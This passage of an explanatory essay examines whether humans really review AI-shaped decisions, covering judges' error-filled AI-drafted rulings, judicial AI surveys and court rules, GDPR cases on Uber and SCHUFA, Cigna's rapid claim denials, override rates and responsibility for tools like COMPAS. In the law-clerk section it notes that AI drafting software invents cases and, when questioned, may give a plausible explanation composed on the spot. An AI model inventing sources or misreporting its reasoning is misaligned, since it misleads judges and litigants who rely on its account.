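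His chambers probably fixed what the state had complained about and checked little else. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings* lists the state's complaints, which covered the wrong parties, the misquoted law, the unsupported facts and the four unknown people, but not an invented case. An opponent's list of errors is a useful start because it is evidence that the draft is unreliable, which gives the judge a reason to check every line, not only those listed.

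On 22 October 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Mississippi, threw out the longer-lasting injunction Wingate had later issued against the law and ordered that a different judge take over the case. The appeals judges' reasons included both the AI errors and their view that he had misread Supreme Court precedents. They imposed no sanction on him and did not decide whether the law is constitutional.

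Wingate had told the Senate that the mistakes came from a failure to confirm information and did not affect the core legal reasoning or the result. Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* reports that one appeals judge asked whether the court could be confident of that. The question is hard to answer in Wingate's favour, because if the invented material influenced the decision, the decision rested partly on fiction. If it had no influence, the published reasons were not the real ones, and the parties could not know what those were. A single false citation in a long ruling might not affect its reasoning, but it is harder to say that of a false account of who was suing and what the law said.

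Both judges also removed the original rulings from public view, explaining that people might otherwise cite them. That is a fair concern, but the appeals judges could read Wingate's first order only because the state had attached a copy to a later motion, and they called themselves "lucky" to have it. A court could avoid both problems by marking a ruling as withdrawn and leaving it public.

### When the winning lawyer writes the order

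The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a law blog, points out that judges in many American state courts commonly have a lawyer for one side prepare the order. The judge can therefore receive an AI draft from someone outside the court who wants to win the case.

*Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025), a Georgia Court of Appeals decision, concerns a dispute like the imaginary divorce case above. Nimat Shahid had moved to Texas, and said that her husband had not tried hard enough to find her before giving notice of the divorce by publication. A trial judge refused to reopen the case in an order that relied on two nonexistent cases. The husband's lawyer appeared to have written the order and had cited the same two cases in an earlier filing, so the judge had two chances to look them up.

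Shahid pointed out the false cases on appeal. The husband's lawyer did not respond to this, and filed a brief in which 11 of the 15 citations were invented or irrelevant. The appeals court cancelled the order, required a new hearing and fined the lawyer $2,500, the most it could. The court suspected AI was involved but made no finding about how the invented cases got into the order.

Shahid's appeal nearly failed because she had not supplied a transcript of the hearing. Without one, Georgia's appeals courts normally presume that the trial judge followed the law. The two invented cases overcame that presumption because the defect was visible in the order itself. If the lawyer's draft had cited real cases but left out an inconvenient fact, the presumption would probably have protected the order.

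Georgia has had other cases since. ABA Journal's *Prosecutor suspended by state supreme court for artificial intelligence use* describes a murder case in which a prosecutor used AI to draft the order denying Hannah Payne a new trial. The order's false citations came up when the case was argued before the Georgia Supreme Court, which later suspended the prosecutor from practising before it for six months. *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake* (Berman, 2026) reports a decision of 10 June 2026 in a case about a school district. The plaintiffs' lawyer had drafted the trial court's order, and the appeals court called the practice of signing such orders "regrettable".

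In Shahid's and Payne's cases, the trial judge's own reading should have been the first check on the order, and it failed. A judge has more reason to be suspicious of a draft written by one side than of a clerk's draft. These orders got through anyway, which suggests that some judges do not look up the citations even when they know the author is partisan.

### Two judges who disclosed what they did

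Christopher McNall, a judge who hears tax cases in the UK's First-tier Tribunal, took a more cautious approach in 2025. In his decision on a request for documents, he said he had used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise the papers. He treated the summaries as a first draft, satisfied himself that they were accurate, and did not use AI for legal research. He thought the matter was suitable for using AI because both sides had made their whole case in writing and he did not have to judge anyone's honesty.

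The main check here was McNall's own reading, which outsiders cannot observe. His disclosure added a second check because it let the parties know to look for omissions. They had written most of what the software summarised, so they were well placed to notice if the decision had missed one of their points. Both checks would be weaker in a case with thousands of pages of evidence, where neither the judge nor the parties could easily compare the summary with the original.

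In ruling T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed a judge's use of ChatGPT. The judge, in Cartagena, had ordered a health insurer to cover an autistic child's treatment without charging fees, and his ruling included questions he had put to ChatGPT and its answers. The Constitutional Court found no breach of due process, because he had reached and justified his decision before using ChatGPT. It also set out principles such as transparency and responsibility, and told the body that runs the judiciary to write guidelines.

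Green and Chen's experiment suggests why it matters whether a judge decides before or after asking ChatGPT, since people did better when they gave their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's. But a reader can't tell from the finished ruling which came first, because a judge who asked ChatGPT at the outset could write the same document. Because the Cartagena judge was open about using ChatGPT, a higher court could at least examine the questions and answers. It could not have done so if he had pasted the answers into his reasons without comment.

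An AI restricted to summaries can still do harm, since a summary that left out the sister's phone number could mislead a judge as easily as a draft ruling that left it out.

### How many judges use AI, and for what

The best US figures come from Jaitley, Linna and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026). In December 2025, they emailed a survey to a random sample of 502 of the country's 1,738 active federal judges, and 112 replied.

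| How often the judge uses any AI tool for work | Share of judges |
|---|---|
| Daily or weekly | 22.4% |
| Monthly | 19.6% |
| Rarely | 19.6% |
| Never | 38.4% |

Legal research was the most common use, reported by 30 percent, followed by reviewing documents at 15.5 percent. Drafting was therefore reported less often than either. Judges preferred AI built into legal databases such as Westlaw to general chatbots such as ChatGPT. With 112 replies, chance alone could move the overall share of users by about nine percentage points in either direction, and judges interested in AI may have been more likely to answer. The survey also began only weeks after the Senate published the letters from Neals and Wingate, which could have made some judges reluctant to mention their own use.

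Staff use of AI may matter more than judges' own use. About 40 percent of judges reported that others in their chambers used AI for legal research, and that includes only the use they knew about. Neals did not know that his intern had used it. A judge may therefore review AI-written text believing that a clerk wrote it, and may check it for the wrong kinds of mistake.

One judge in three permits chambers staff to use AI, 20.4 percent formally prohibit it, 17.6 percent discourage it without a ban, and 24.1 percent have no official policy. Only about four in ten reported that court administrators had offered them training, and three-quarters of those judges accepted.

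Judges' use of AI is probably growing. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) reports that federal judges are trying AI for jury instructions, summaries of a case's procedural history, and questions to ask at hearings. One magistrate judge used it during a hearing to research a point that had just come up. Using AI for hearing questions is relatively safe, because the lawyers will answer them in open court and a bad question wastes only a few minutes.

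Figures from outside the United States are less precise. *Bias in Adjudication and the Promise of AI* (Peluso Lopes, 2025) cites a UNESCO survey in which 44 percent of "judicial operators" used generative AI for work. That term includes people other than judges, so the figure does not show how many rulings were written with the help of AI.

### What court rules reserve for the judge

Court authorities in several countries have issued rules that allow AI to assist but require a judge to decide and remain responsible. China's Supreme People's Court took the firmest position in a December 2022 opinion, declaring that AI may not decide cases in place of judges however far the technology advances, that its output is only for reference, and that judges may stop using it at any time. UNESCO's guidelines for courts also treat AI as an aid to human judges.

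The rules differ more on how a judge may use AI and who must be told. The guidance for judges in England and Wales, first issued in December 2023 and revised since, makes them personally responsible for whatever appears in their name. It accepts AI for tasks such as summarising text but advises against using it for legal research or analysis. Judges there generally do not have to disclose their preparatory work, so McNall's statement went further than the guidance required.

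Under Resolution 615 of 2025 from Brazil's National Council of Justice, a judge who uses generative AI to help write a ruling may choose whether to mention it in the text, but the court's internal system must record the use automatically. That could be the most useful provision in any of these rules, because it does not depend on the judge's memory or honesty. If someone later found an invented case in a ruling, investigators could check whether the judge had used AI and look for other rulings produced in the same way. The parties would still not know that AI was used unless the judge told them or the court opened its records.

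The US federal courts have only interim guidance on AI, dated 31 July 2025. According to the summary that the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) gave the Senate, the guidance warns judges and staff not to delegate core judicial functions to AI, including deciding cases, and urges extreme caution on novel legal questions. Users should independently verify everything the software produces and consider whether to disclose that they used it. These are recommendations, and individual courts define which tasks are acceptable. Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026) reports that each of the 94 federal districts is responsible for its own policy. Some states are stricter. New York's policy of October 2025 limits judges and court staff to approved generative AI products and requires training, according to The Law Reporters' *New York State Courts Issue AI Use Policy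 for Judges and Staff* (2025).

Wingate's and Neals's rulings would have broken nearly all of these rules, and the AI use in Neals's chambers broke a rule already in place. The rules are harder to apply to a judge who reads an AI draft, changes a few sentences and sincerely agrees with it. A rule that the judge must decide the case does not settle whether that judge has decided it or only consented to the draft. Independent verification, in the American guidance, comes closer to a practical test, but a judge can verify only what is in the draft.

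### The comparison with law clerks

Defenders of AI drafting can reply that judges have signed other people's drafts for generations. American judges often have law clerks, usually recent graduates, write first drafts, and few people think those rulings illegitimate. If a judge can supervise a clerk with a year's experience, it is not obvious why the same judge couldn't supervise software that can draw on far more law.

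A judge does not have to write a ruling personally, and a clerk who drafts one can also omit a fact or misread a case. But judges rely on clerks partly because of how clerks work. A clerk has normally read the file and may have watched the hearing. The judge can ask why the draft doesn't mention the sister's phone number, and the clerk can remember whether they considered it. Software will also answer that question, but its answer may be a plausible explanation composed on the spot. A British judge quoted in Smith's *No judicial drones* made a similar point, saying that AI "isn't really undertaking that process" when it sets out the reasoning behind a decision.

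Clerks and language models also tend to make different mistakes. A clerk who is unsure of a point will often say so, or write about it awkwardly. A clerk would have to be dishonest to invent a case, so judges have never had much reason to check for invented cases. Judges who learned to review clerks' drafts may therefore miss the errors typical of AI. This difference could shrink as models improve, since a newer model that can search a legal database should invent fewer cases than the tools used in 2025, and might omit fewer precedents than a tired clerk. A court could test whether judges miss more errors in AI drafts by giving them drafts from both, with known errors planted in each, and counting the errors they catch.

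The comparison also assumes that judges supervise clerks well. Smith describes a study of 12 British judges, including five from the UK Supreme Court, where judges typically write their own judgments. One said that an assistant might research the cases or prepare a chronology, but the judge would then read the cases and documents personally. AI could do the assistant's part of this work without much danger. Using AI would be riskier for a judge who signs drafts after a quick read, though that judge already takes a risk when clerks write them.

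The British judges worried that the routine might not last. One feared relying on AI output without checking the source documents, and others feared that people would lose their skills. A junior judge who has always started from a finished draft may never learn to notice what a draft leaves out. Even so, some could imagine AI writing first drafts in high-volume courts, or fully resolving some small claims. One contrasted a £500 dispute over a used car with sending someone to prison or taking away their children.

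In the cases that went wrong, Neals and Wingate had staff who used AI, so each judge's trust in a person extended to text that the person had not written and perhaps had not read. The retired federal judge Shira Scheindlin, quoted in ABA Journal's *Who—or what—is to blame for 2 federal judges' error-filled withdrawn opinions?*, expected most judges to tell their clerks to check everything AI produces. That is sensible, but it makes the clerk the real reviewer, and the judge then needs some way of knowing that the clerk did the checking, such as Wingate's printed cases.

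### What an appeal can catch

A second reply is that higher courts exist to correct mistakes, as they did for Shahid and for the state of Mississippi. An appeal also brings in people with a strong motive to look for errors, a motive the judge's staff may lack.

But appeals are slow, and some mistakes never reach one. Shahid asked the court to reopen her divorce in October 2023, and in June 2025 she won only a new hearing. A company in CorMedix's position usually cannot appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a lawsuit, so Neals withdrew his opinion in response to a lawyer's letter rather than a higher court's ruling. The lawyer had not asked him to change the result. Other litigants lose the chance to challenge an error because of their own lawyers' mistakes. In March 2026, Berman reported on a party who had forfeited the objection that a court relied on fictional cases. People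 without a lawyer are even less likely to discover that a citation is false, and many cannot afford to appeal.

Appeals judges also see mainly what the parties show them and what is in the record. They can confirm in minutes that *Cousins* does not exist, but they could discover that a draft framed the question badly only by studying the case almost as closely as the trial judge should have. On many factual points, they also defer to the trial judge. That deference makes sense if the judge weighed the evidence, but much less if software chose which evidence to mention and the judge approved the choice. An appeals court usually cannot tell which happened.

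A successful appeal can also hurt people who did nothing wrong. The teachers, students and parents who challenged Mississippi's law had won an order protecting them. They lost it partly because of errors in the judge's chambers, before any appeals court had decided whether their challenge was right. The state can now enforce the law while a new judge considers the case.

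## How courts and regulators tell real review from rubber-stamping

In Europe, a court or regulator may have to work out whether an organisation's staff really reviewed a decision, because this can decide whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies. Drivers, borrowers and job seekers have questioned whether staff at companies and public offices really review decisions. The same doubt arises about judges, since an appeals court can rarely tell whether a judge weighed the evidence or just approved a draft.

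### Two reviewers in Kraków

Uber uses software that applies dozens of rules to spot possible fraud by drivers. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* describes a case brought by four drivers after Uber closed their accounts for alleged fraud and told each of them the decision was final. The drivers argued that software had made the decision. Uber replied that the software only flagged possible fraud, and that two members of its risk team then examined each case under internal protocols that required them to consider other facts as well as the software's output.

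According to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, the court concluded in 2021 that there had been "meaningful human intervention" in Uber's account closures. It based this on Uber's explanation that closing an account took a unanimous decision by two members of a specialised team.

Either reviewer could have saved a driver's account, which would be a strong safeguard if the team worked as it was supposed to. The lower court had relied on a description of that process, but on 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal looked for evidence of what the team had done. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that the team was based in Kraków and that Uber had not shown the team's work to be much more than "a purely symbolic act". The appeal court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team spoke to a driver after a temporary block and then decided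 whether to make it permanent.

For three of the four drivers, Uber did not explain how its staff had influenced the decision, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted them. It ruled that Uber had closed their accounts by solely automated means, in breach of Article 22. Uber had interviewed the fourth driver before closing the account, and the court found that this made real human involvement plausible.

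Interviewing the driver is reasonable evidence of real review, though not conclusive. An employee can interview a driver after making up their mind, and a careful investigator might settle a case from trip records without calling anyone. The Court of Appeal held that Uber, which had the records, had failed to show what its reviewers did, but it did not establish that they had ignored the files. Expecting the company to show this is fair to drivers, who can't see how it reviews their cases, but a company whose reviewers were careful and kept no notes could also lose.

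The court decided a linked case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, whose drivers complained that it kept a secret "fraud probability score" for each of them (*Data Justice Stories*, 2022). *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) reports that the court treated several processes at the two companies as automated decisions, including assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers and producing fraud scores. A company that puts a person in charge of dismissals may therefore still be making automated decisions about the same drivers every day.

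The drivers mainly wanted to know how the software worked, and their right to an explanation also depended on whether the human review was real. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("explain it to me one more time"), criticises the court for limiting that right to solely automated decisions. Under that reading, a driver whose case a person really reviewed has no right to an explanation, even if software first flagged him as a suspect. Metikoš prefers the approach of Austria's regulator, which in 2020 granted a request for an explanation although the decision was not fully automated. The Dutch approach also risks being circular, because a driver may need the explanation to show that nobody reviewed the case. The three drivers avoided this problem only because the court expected Uber to provide the evidence.

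In October 2023 the District Court found that Uber still had not given two drivers the information the Court of Appeal had ordered, and that it owed €584,000 in penalties. The figure comes from *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement by ADCU, the union that supported the drivers. According to the union, Uber had sent more details of its human review but nothing meaningful about the factors the software used.

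### A fine for leaving people out

In a second dispute, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), imposed a much larger penalty, fining Uber about EUR 825 million (European Data Protection Board, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, 8 October 2026). The AP made the decision on 17 August and confirmed it on 21 August, according to Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The fine would be the second-largest yet under the GDPR. By PPC Land's calculation in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), it equals about 1.85 percent of Uber's worldwide turnover, a little under half the legal maximum.

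The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covers events between 2018 and 2022. The AP found that software had suspended drivers for suspected fraud, and had suspended or permanently removed drivers for low customer ratings. *Automated decisions* (2026), by CNIL, the French regulator that received the complaints, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention". The AP also found that Uber had told drivers too little about these decisions. It accepts that Uber has since stopped both violations.

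Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. The company told Reuters that fraud suspensions were usually brief, that a person reviewed those cases before any permanent removal, and that it had never automated permanent removals. It also called the fine disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes other years and drivers whom Uber suspended temporarily. Still, the fine could be reduced or annulled. According to a May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land, close to 40 percent of GDPR fines, by value, had been annulled or were under challenge.

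Company records should be able to settle the dispute over whether software removed drivers permanently. The suspensions raise a harder question about when a person must review a case. Uber argues that people reviewed fraud cases before the final step, but by then a suspended driver had already lost income. The AP says a person should have reviewed the case before the suspension.

A dishonest driver could then go on overcharging passengers until a reviewer was free. A short suspension is only partly like a bank freezing a card after a strange payment, since most people can pay another way for a day or two, while a driver may have no other work. Article 22 might allow instant blocks if Uber could show they were necessary for its contracts with drivers, but Uber would then have to offer each driver human intervention and a chance to contest the block.

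### When the score is already the decision

Uber ran both the software and the review team. In many industries, one company produces a score and another acts on it, so it is less obvious where the human reviewer should be.

SCHUFA is a German company that scores people's creditworthiness for banks, landlords and others. Biber describes how a person with a poor score asked SCHUFA in 2018 how it had calculated the score. The company gave only a general description and treated the rest as a trade secret. If only a bank's refusal counted as a decision, such a person would have no way to get an explanation, because SCHUFA could reply that it had not decided anything and the bank could not explain a score it had bought.

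In March 2023, Advocate General Pikamäe, an adviser to the EU Court of Justice, argued that a credit score tends to predetermine the bank's decision, making the bank's own step purely formal. That December, the court ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision when the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it, according to the summary in *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026).

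Before the SCHUFA ruling, a bank could point to the employee who signed the refusal. That signature no longer helps if the employee nearly always follows the credit score, because the legal decision may already have been made when SCHUFA produced the score, without anyone considering the applicant. SCHUFA could in theory have its own staff review each score before sending it out, but they would have little to check it against. A bank employee is better placed because they can ask about a recent pay rise or a debt the applicant has since repaid. The score stops being the decision only if such facts have a real chance of changing the result.

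SCHUFA's legal position therefore depends, awkwardly, on how its customers use its scores. Suppose it sends the same poor score to two banks. One automatically refuses the applicant. At the other, an employee reviews the applicant's accounts and approves the loan. The score is probably an automated decision in the first case and not in the second, although SCHUFA did the same work for both.

It is also unclear how to tell whether a bank draws strongly on a score. If a bank refuses 95 of every 100 applicants with poor scores, its staff may simply be following the score, or they may have read every file and found that 95 were bad risks, as an accurate score would predict. To distinguish the two, a court would need to know what else the staff looked at.

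The ruling leaves some doubt about software that only chooses whom to investigate. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) accepts that authorities may select people this way without a specific law, provided they have first examined the risk of discrimination and a person then assesses the case with "meaningful human intervention". The distinction is sensible because picking someone for a check is not the same as finding them guilty of fraud, though being picked can itself be harmful. Biber recounts a 2020 case in which a court in The Hague held that a risk report from SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, significantly affected a person's private life even though it had no legal effect. The court found that the law behind SyRI violated the right to privacy, but it did not decide whether Article 22 applied.

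### Advisers in Austria, clerks in Poland

Austria's public employment service developed a system that predicts job seekers' chances of finding work and sorts them into three groups, which influence what support they get. The country's data protection authority stopped the system in 2020, before its planned national launch. In September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court found that, because of the controls on how advisers would use the system, decisions made with it were not solely automated.

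Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London's local councils, lists those controls. The employment service trained advisers to make their own assessment, had people routinely scrutinise the results, kept records, and had a process for moderating decisions. Advisers were to discuss the outcome with the job seeker, who had a right to an independent review.

This arrangement is more convincing than the one Uber described. The discussion matters most because it lets a job seeker point out, for example, that the system counted two years of caring for a parent as unemployment. It also most resembles the interview that persuaded the Amsterdam court in the fourth driver's case. But most of the list consists of the employment service's instructions and training for advisers, and the court had little everyday use to examine because the authority had stopped the system before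 its launch. Busy advisers may skip the discussion, and records from a year of use might have supported a different ruling.

For several years from 2014, Polish job centres used a computerised questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what kinds of help they could receive. Clerks could change the result. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that they did so in 0.58 percent of cases. Suggested explanations included lack of time, fear of supervisors, and a belief that the computer was objective.

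The figure and the explanations suggest that the clerks' power to disagree meant little in practice, but the figure may understate their influence. A clerk who thought a profile was unfair could have recorded the job seeker's answers differently to get another profile, and the statistics would not have shown an override. The Polish courts did not settle whether the clerks' review was meaningful. In 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal objected to the system because a ministerial regulation, rather than an act of parliament, set out what data it could use. The government abandoned the system the following year.

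Austria had more extensive controls than Poland, but the two systems are hard to compare fairly because the evidence is mostly about design in Austria and results in Poland. If Austrian advisers had changed only one result in 170, the court would have had to ask whether their training made any difference.

### Claims denied in about a second

The American health insurer Cigna faced questions about a different measure, the time its doctors spent on each case. Its software, PxDx, checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is one for which Cigna considers the test or treatment appropriate. If it isn't, a company doctor signs the denial. In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, citing internal company records, reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

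At 1.2 seconds each, all 300,000 denials would take about 100 hours. Reading each patient's file for five minutes would have taken 25,000 hours. The average may overstate the attention each claim received, because a former Cigna doctor described approving denials in batches of 50. A doctor who submits a batch in a minute averages 1.2 seconds per claim but may not have looked at any of them.

Cigna replied that PxDx is simple sorting technology rather than artificial intelligence, that it speeds up payment for common and fairly cheap procedures, and that the review takes place after treatment, so no one goes without care because of it. The last point holds only for the treatment under review, since a patient who gets an unexpected bill may put off the next test. The argument about simplicity is stronger. If a policy plainly doesn't cover a test for a given diagnosis, a doctor has little to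 weigh, and comparing two codes doesn't take medical training.

But that argument makes it harder to explain why Cigna needed a doctor's signature. If the denials followed mechanically from the codes, the doctor added nothing. If they required medical judgment, a second was not enough time to exercise it. Cigna could avoid this dilemma by calling the denials administrative, if the wording of its policies and state insurance law allow it.

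Patients sued in California in July 2023, arguing that their policies promised a medical decision by a doctor. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed. At that stage the judge had to assume that the patients' allegations were true, and so did not decide how the doctors had worked.

### What each kind of evidence can show

The judges, regulators and journalists in these disputes relied on different evidence, partly because of what they could obtain.

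| Evidence | Where it mattered | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to change the result | Uber's first hearing, in 2021 | The reviewer was able to disagree | Whether the reviewer ever did |
| Training and instructions | Austria | What the organisation expected of its staff | What staff did on a busy day |
| Records of individual cases | Uber's appeal, in 2023 | What the reviewer looked at and whom they spoke to | Notes that staff filled in as a formality |
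| Time per case | Cigna | That nobody could have read the file | Whether a slower reviewer was paying attention |
| Override rate | Poland | How often review changed the result | Whether the changes, or the lack of them, were right |

A reviewer's authority and training are the weakest evidence that a review took place. The Dutch regulator seems to recognise this. PPC Land reports that the regulator's 2025 draft guidance expects reviewers to have real authority to overrule the software and to use that authority when a case calls for it. An organisation can show that its reviewers do so only by producing actual cases.

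Review time is most informative at the extremes. A doctor cannot read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so a review that short is a rubber stamp unless the file was irrelevant to the decision. Forty seconds is plenty of time to check whether a claimant's savings exceed a legal limit but far too little to go through three months of bank statements, so a regulator should compare the time with what the task requires. An average can also hide the fact that a reviewer spent twenty minutes on one difficult case and approved the next fifty unread, though that may be sensible if the fifty were simple.

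Case records are the best evidence on the list, especially if they contain something the software could not have supplied, such as a driver's explanation of a detour. Language models weaken this evidence because they can write a thoughtful note about a file that no one opened. A record of which documents a reviewer opened, and when, would be harder to fake.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* says it is almost impossible to prove from outside that a human really made a decision. That is probably right about what someone was thinking, but courts often have to infer that from what the person did. The larger obstacle is that the organisation holds nearly all the evidence. The French drivers needed help from a digital rights group to get data about the algorithms, and the reporting on Cigna depended on internal records that patients would never see. Many people never ask for human intervention,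 and PPC Land cites a survey in which nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know they had a right to it.

### Reading an override rate

A low override rate is not enough to prove either that reviewers are rubber-stamping or that the software is good. The rate is easy to calculate and looks objective, so people may take a low one as proof of rubber-stamping, and organisations may present it as proof that their software is good. In the invented example below, three offices each handle 1,000 cases, and the reviewers in each change ten results.

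| | Errors by the software | Results changed | Changes that were right | Errors left after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | 10 | 10 | 9 | 2 |
| Office B | 200 | 10 | 10 | 190 |
| Office C | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |

All three offices have an override rate of 1 percent, so the rate alone can't distinguish them. Office A's reviewer fixes nine of the software's ten errors and introduces one. Office B's reviewer is right every time they intervene but misses 190 errors. Office C's reviewer misses all ten of the software's errors and introduces ten more.

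Reviewers cannot have corrected more errors than the number of results they changed. This limit is useful once someone estimates how often the software is wrong, for instance by having experienced staff decide a random sample of cases without seeing its output. Suppose such a sample had shown that 5 percent of Poland's profiles were wrong. The clerks changed 0.58 percent of profiles, so they could have corrected at most about 12 percent of the errors. They could have caught every error only if the questionnaire was wrong less than once in 170 cases, which is hard to believe of a short questionnaire about something as complicated as a person's job prospects.

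Courts and regulators can also check whether reviewers override the software more often when it is wrong. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County departed from their tool more often when a fault made it show the wrong score, which is good evidence that they were checking it. If overrides are equally common whether the software is right or wrong, the reviewers are catching its errors no better than chance. If one official changes 8 percent of results and a colleague with similar cases changes none, at least one of them is probably not reviewing well, though the figures aren't enough to tell which.

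Some real review doesn't show up in the override rate. If an official phones the claimant and then confirms a refusal, it counts the same as a refusal signed unread. An official may also send a doubtful case back for more documents before there is any decision to override.

A high override rate is no more reliable a sign of real review than a low one. The bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city often overrode recommendations, but most did no better than chance when doing so. A regulator who demanded a minimum rate would make matters worse, because staff could meet a 5 percent target by changing one result in twenty without reading any.

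## Who answers for a decision that a machine shaped

Proving that someone reviewed a case does not establish who should be responsible for the result. Sharkey wants the person who controls a serious decision also to be responsible for it. But people use "responsible" in several senses. A person is answerable for a decision if others can require them to give reasons for it, liable if they bear the consequences when it goes wrong, and in control if they could have decided otherwise and knew enough to do so deliberately.

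### Answerable, liable and in control

Control over a decision, the duty to explain it and liability for the harm it causes often fall to different people. An American judge controls a sentence and must explain it, but a defendant generally can't sue the judge for damages over a bad ruling. A benefits office can be liable for errors in software it bought, even if it had no way to find them. For this reason, the Joint Committee on Human Rights wants responsibility to fall on whoever is best able to prevent the harm.

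A person can also take part in a decision without having the power to change it. An opinion article in The New Daily (2026) describes how Australia now sets support packages for older people. An assessor evaluates the older person and enters the data, a program calculates the package, and the assessor cannot override the result. A family who thinks the package is too small will probably ask the assessor why, although the assessor controlled only the data.

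The kind of responsibility that matters depends on what the injured person needs. Compensation requires someone who can pay, whether or not they were at fault. An explanation requires someone who knows why the decision was made. Blaming someone is fair only if they had some control over the decision.

### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out two conditions for human control. It starts from a theory of free will in which people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and they have accepted that process as their own. For example, someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin for the result.

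Their tracking condition requires a system, including the people in it, to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. If those reasons changed, its behaviour should change too. They give the example of software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did well only because most of the wolves stood in snow, so it would have called a husky in snow a wolf.

Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands both what it can do and that others may justifiably hold them to account for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commander's business, and a commander who accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. Neither the programmers nor the commander meets the condition, so there is a gap in responsibility even though everyone means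 well.

Suppose a judge is sentencing a 19-year-old with a high risk score. As in Virginia, his age raises the score, but the judge thinks it also makes him less blameworthy. The court satisfies tracking if the judge can and does give that reason its proper weight, and fails if the judge imposes whatever sentence usually goes with the score. One could test this by changing a fact that ought to matter, such as the defendant's age, and seeing whether the sentence changes in the right direction.

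Tracing is harder to satisfy. The judge knows that the defendant, the public and a higher court may all object to the sentence, but may not know how often the score is wrong. The company that built the tool may know how often, but regards the sentence as the judge's decision. Much the same gap exists between the programmers and the commander.

A judge can narrow the gap in responsibility by asking questions before using a tool's score. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that people who work with a system have a duty to check that it will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers must not make this check unduly hard. A drunk driver is responsible for a crash because they chose to drink, and a judge who never asked how a tool was tested would similarly have a poor excuse for trusting it. If the judge asked and the company that sold the tool refused to answer, more responsibility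 would shift to the company and whoever bought the tool.

This account is less demanding than Sharkey's, because the person who meets the tracing condition could be a designer or an official who acted long before the case. Meeting its conditions also doesn't guarantee good decisions. A cruel sentencing program could track the reasons of a cruel legislature, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system under human control can still serve bad goals.

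### A formula nobody in court could see

*State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin decision that Green criticises for making a doubtful tool acceptable, describes such a gap in practice. Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included COMPAS scores that rated him a high risk on all three of the tool's scales, along with a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is.

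The prosecutor used the risk assessment to argue about the sentence anyway. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. The two sentences added up to six years in prison and five years under supervision.

Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, treats how it weighs each fact as a trade secret. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process because he could not check whether the court was sentencing him on accurate information. He also objected that the score described groups of people rather than him, and that it took his gender into account.

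The court rejected all three arguments. According to FindLaw's copy of the opinion, *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, Loomis's report listed 21 questions and their answers, including that the police had arrested him 12 times. He could correct any wrong answer and argue that other facts made the score misleading. That would protect a defendant whose file contains another man's arrests, but it is little help when the formula gives too much weight to arrests that are real.

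The court did set limits. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or treat them as the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely under supervision. They must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Every sentencing report with a COMPAS score must now carry these limits and should add five warnings:

- The company has kept its method secret.
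- The scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies question whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- No one had yet completed a study checking the tool on Wisconsin's population.
- The tool's developers built it for prison and probation staff, not for sentencing.

A judge can sometimes give good reasons for relying on a method they do not understand. Few judges could explain the chemistry of a blood-alcohol test, but they can point to people who have tested it and whom the defence can question. The missing Wisconsin study was therefore at least as serious a problem as the secrecy. Loomis's expert witness testified that the court did not know whether COMPAS was comparing Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

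The state's highest court knew little more about COMPAS. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the justices had repeatedly asked both sides how the tool worked and that "few answers were available". The court had also refused Northpointe's request to file a brief about it. Abrahamson would have required judges to discuss a tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record whenever they consider it. That would give a defendant something to challenge, but a judge who knew only the five warnings could discuss the tool's weaknesses in far more detail than its strengths.

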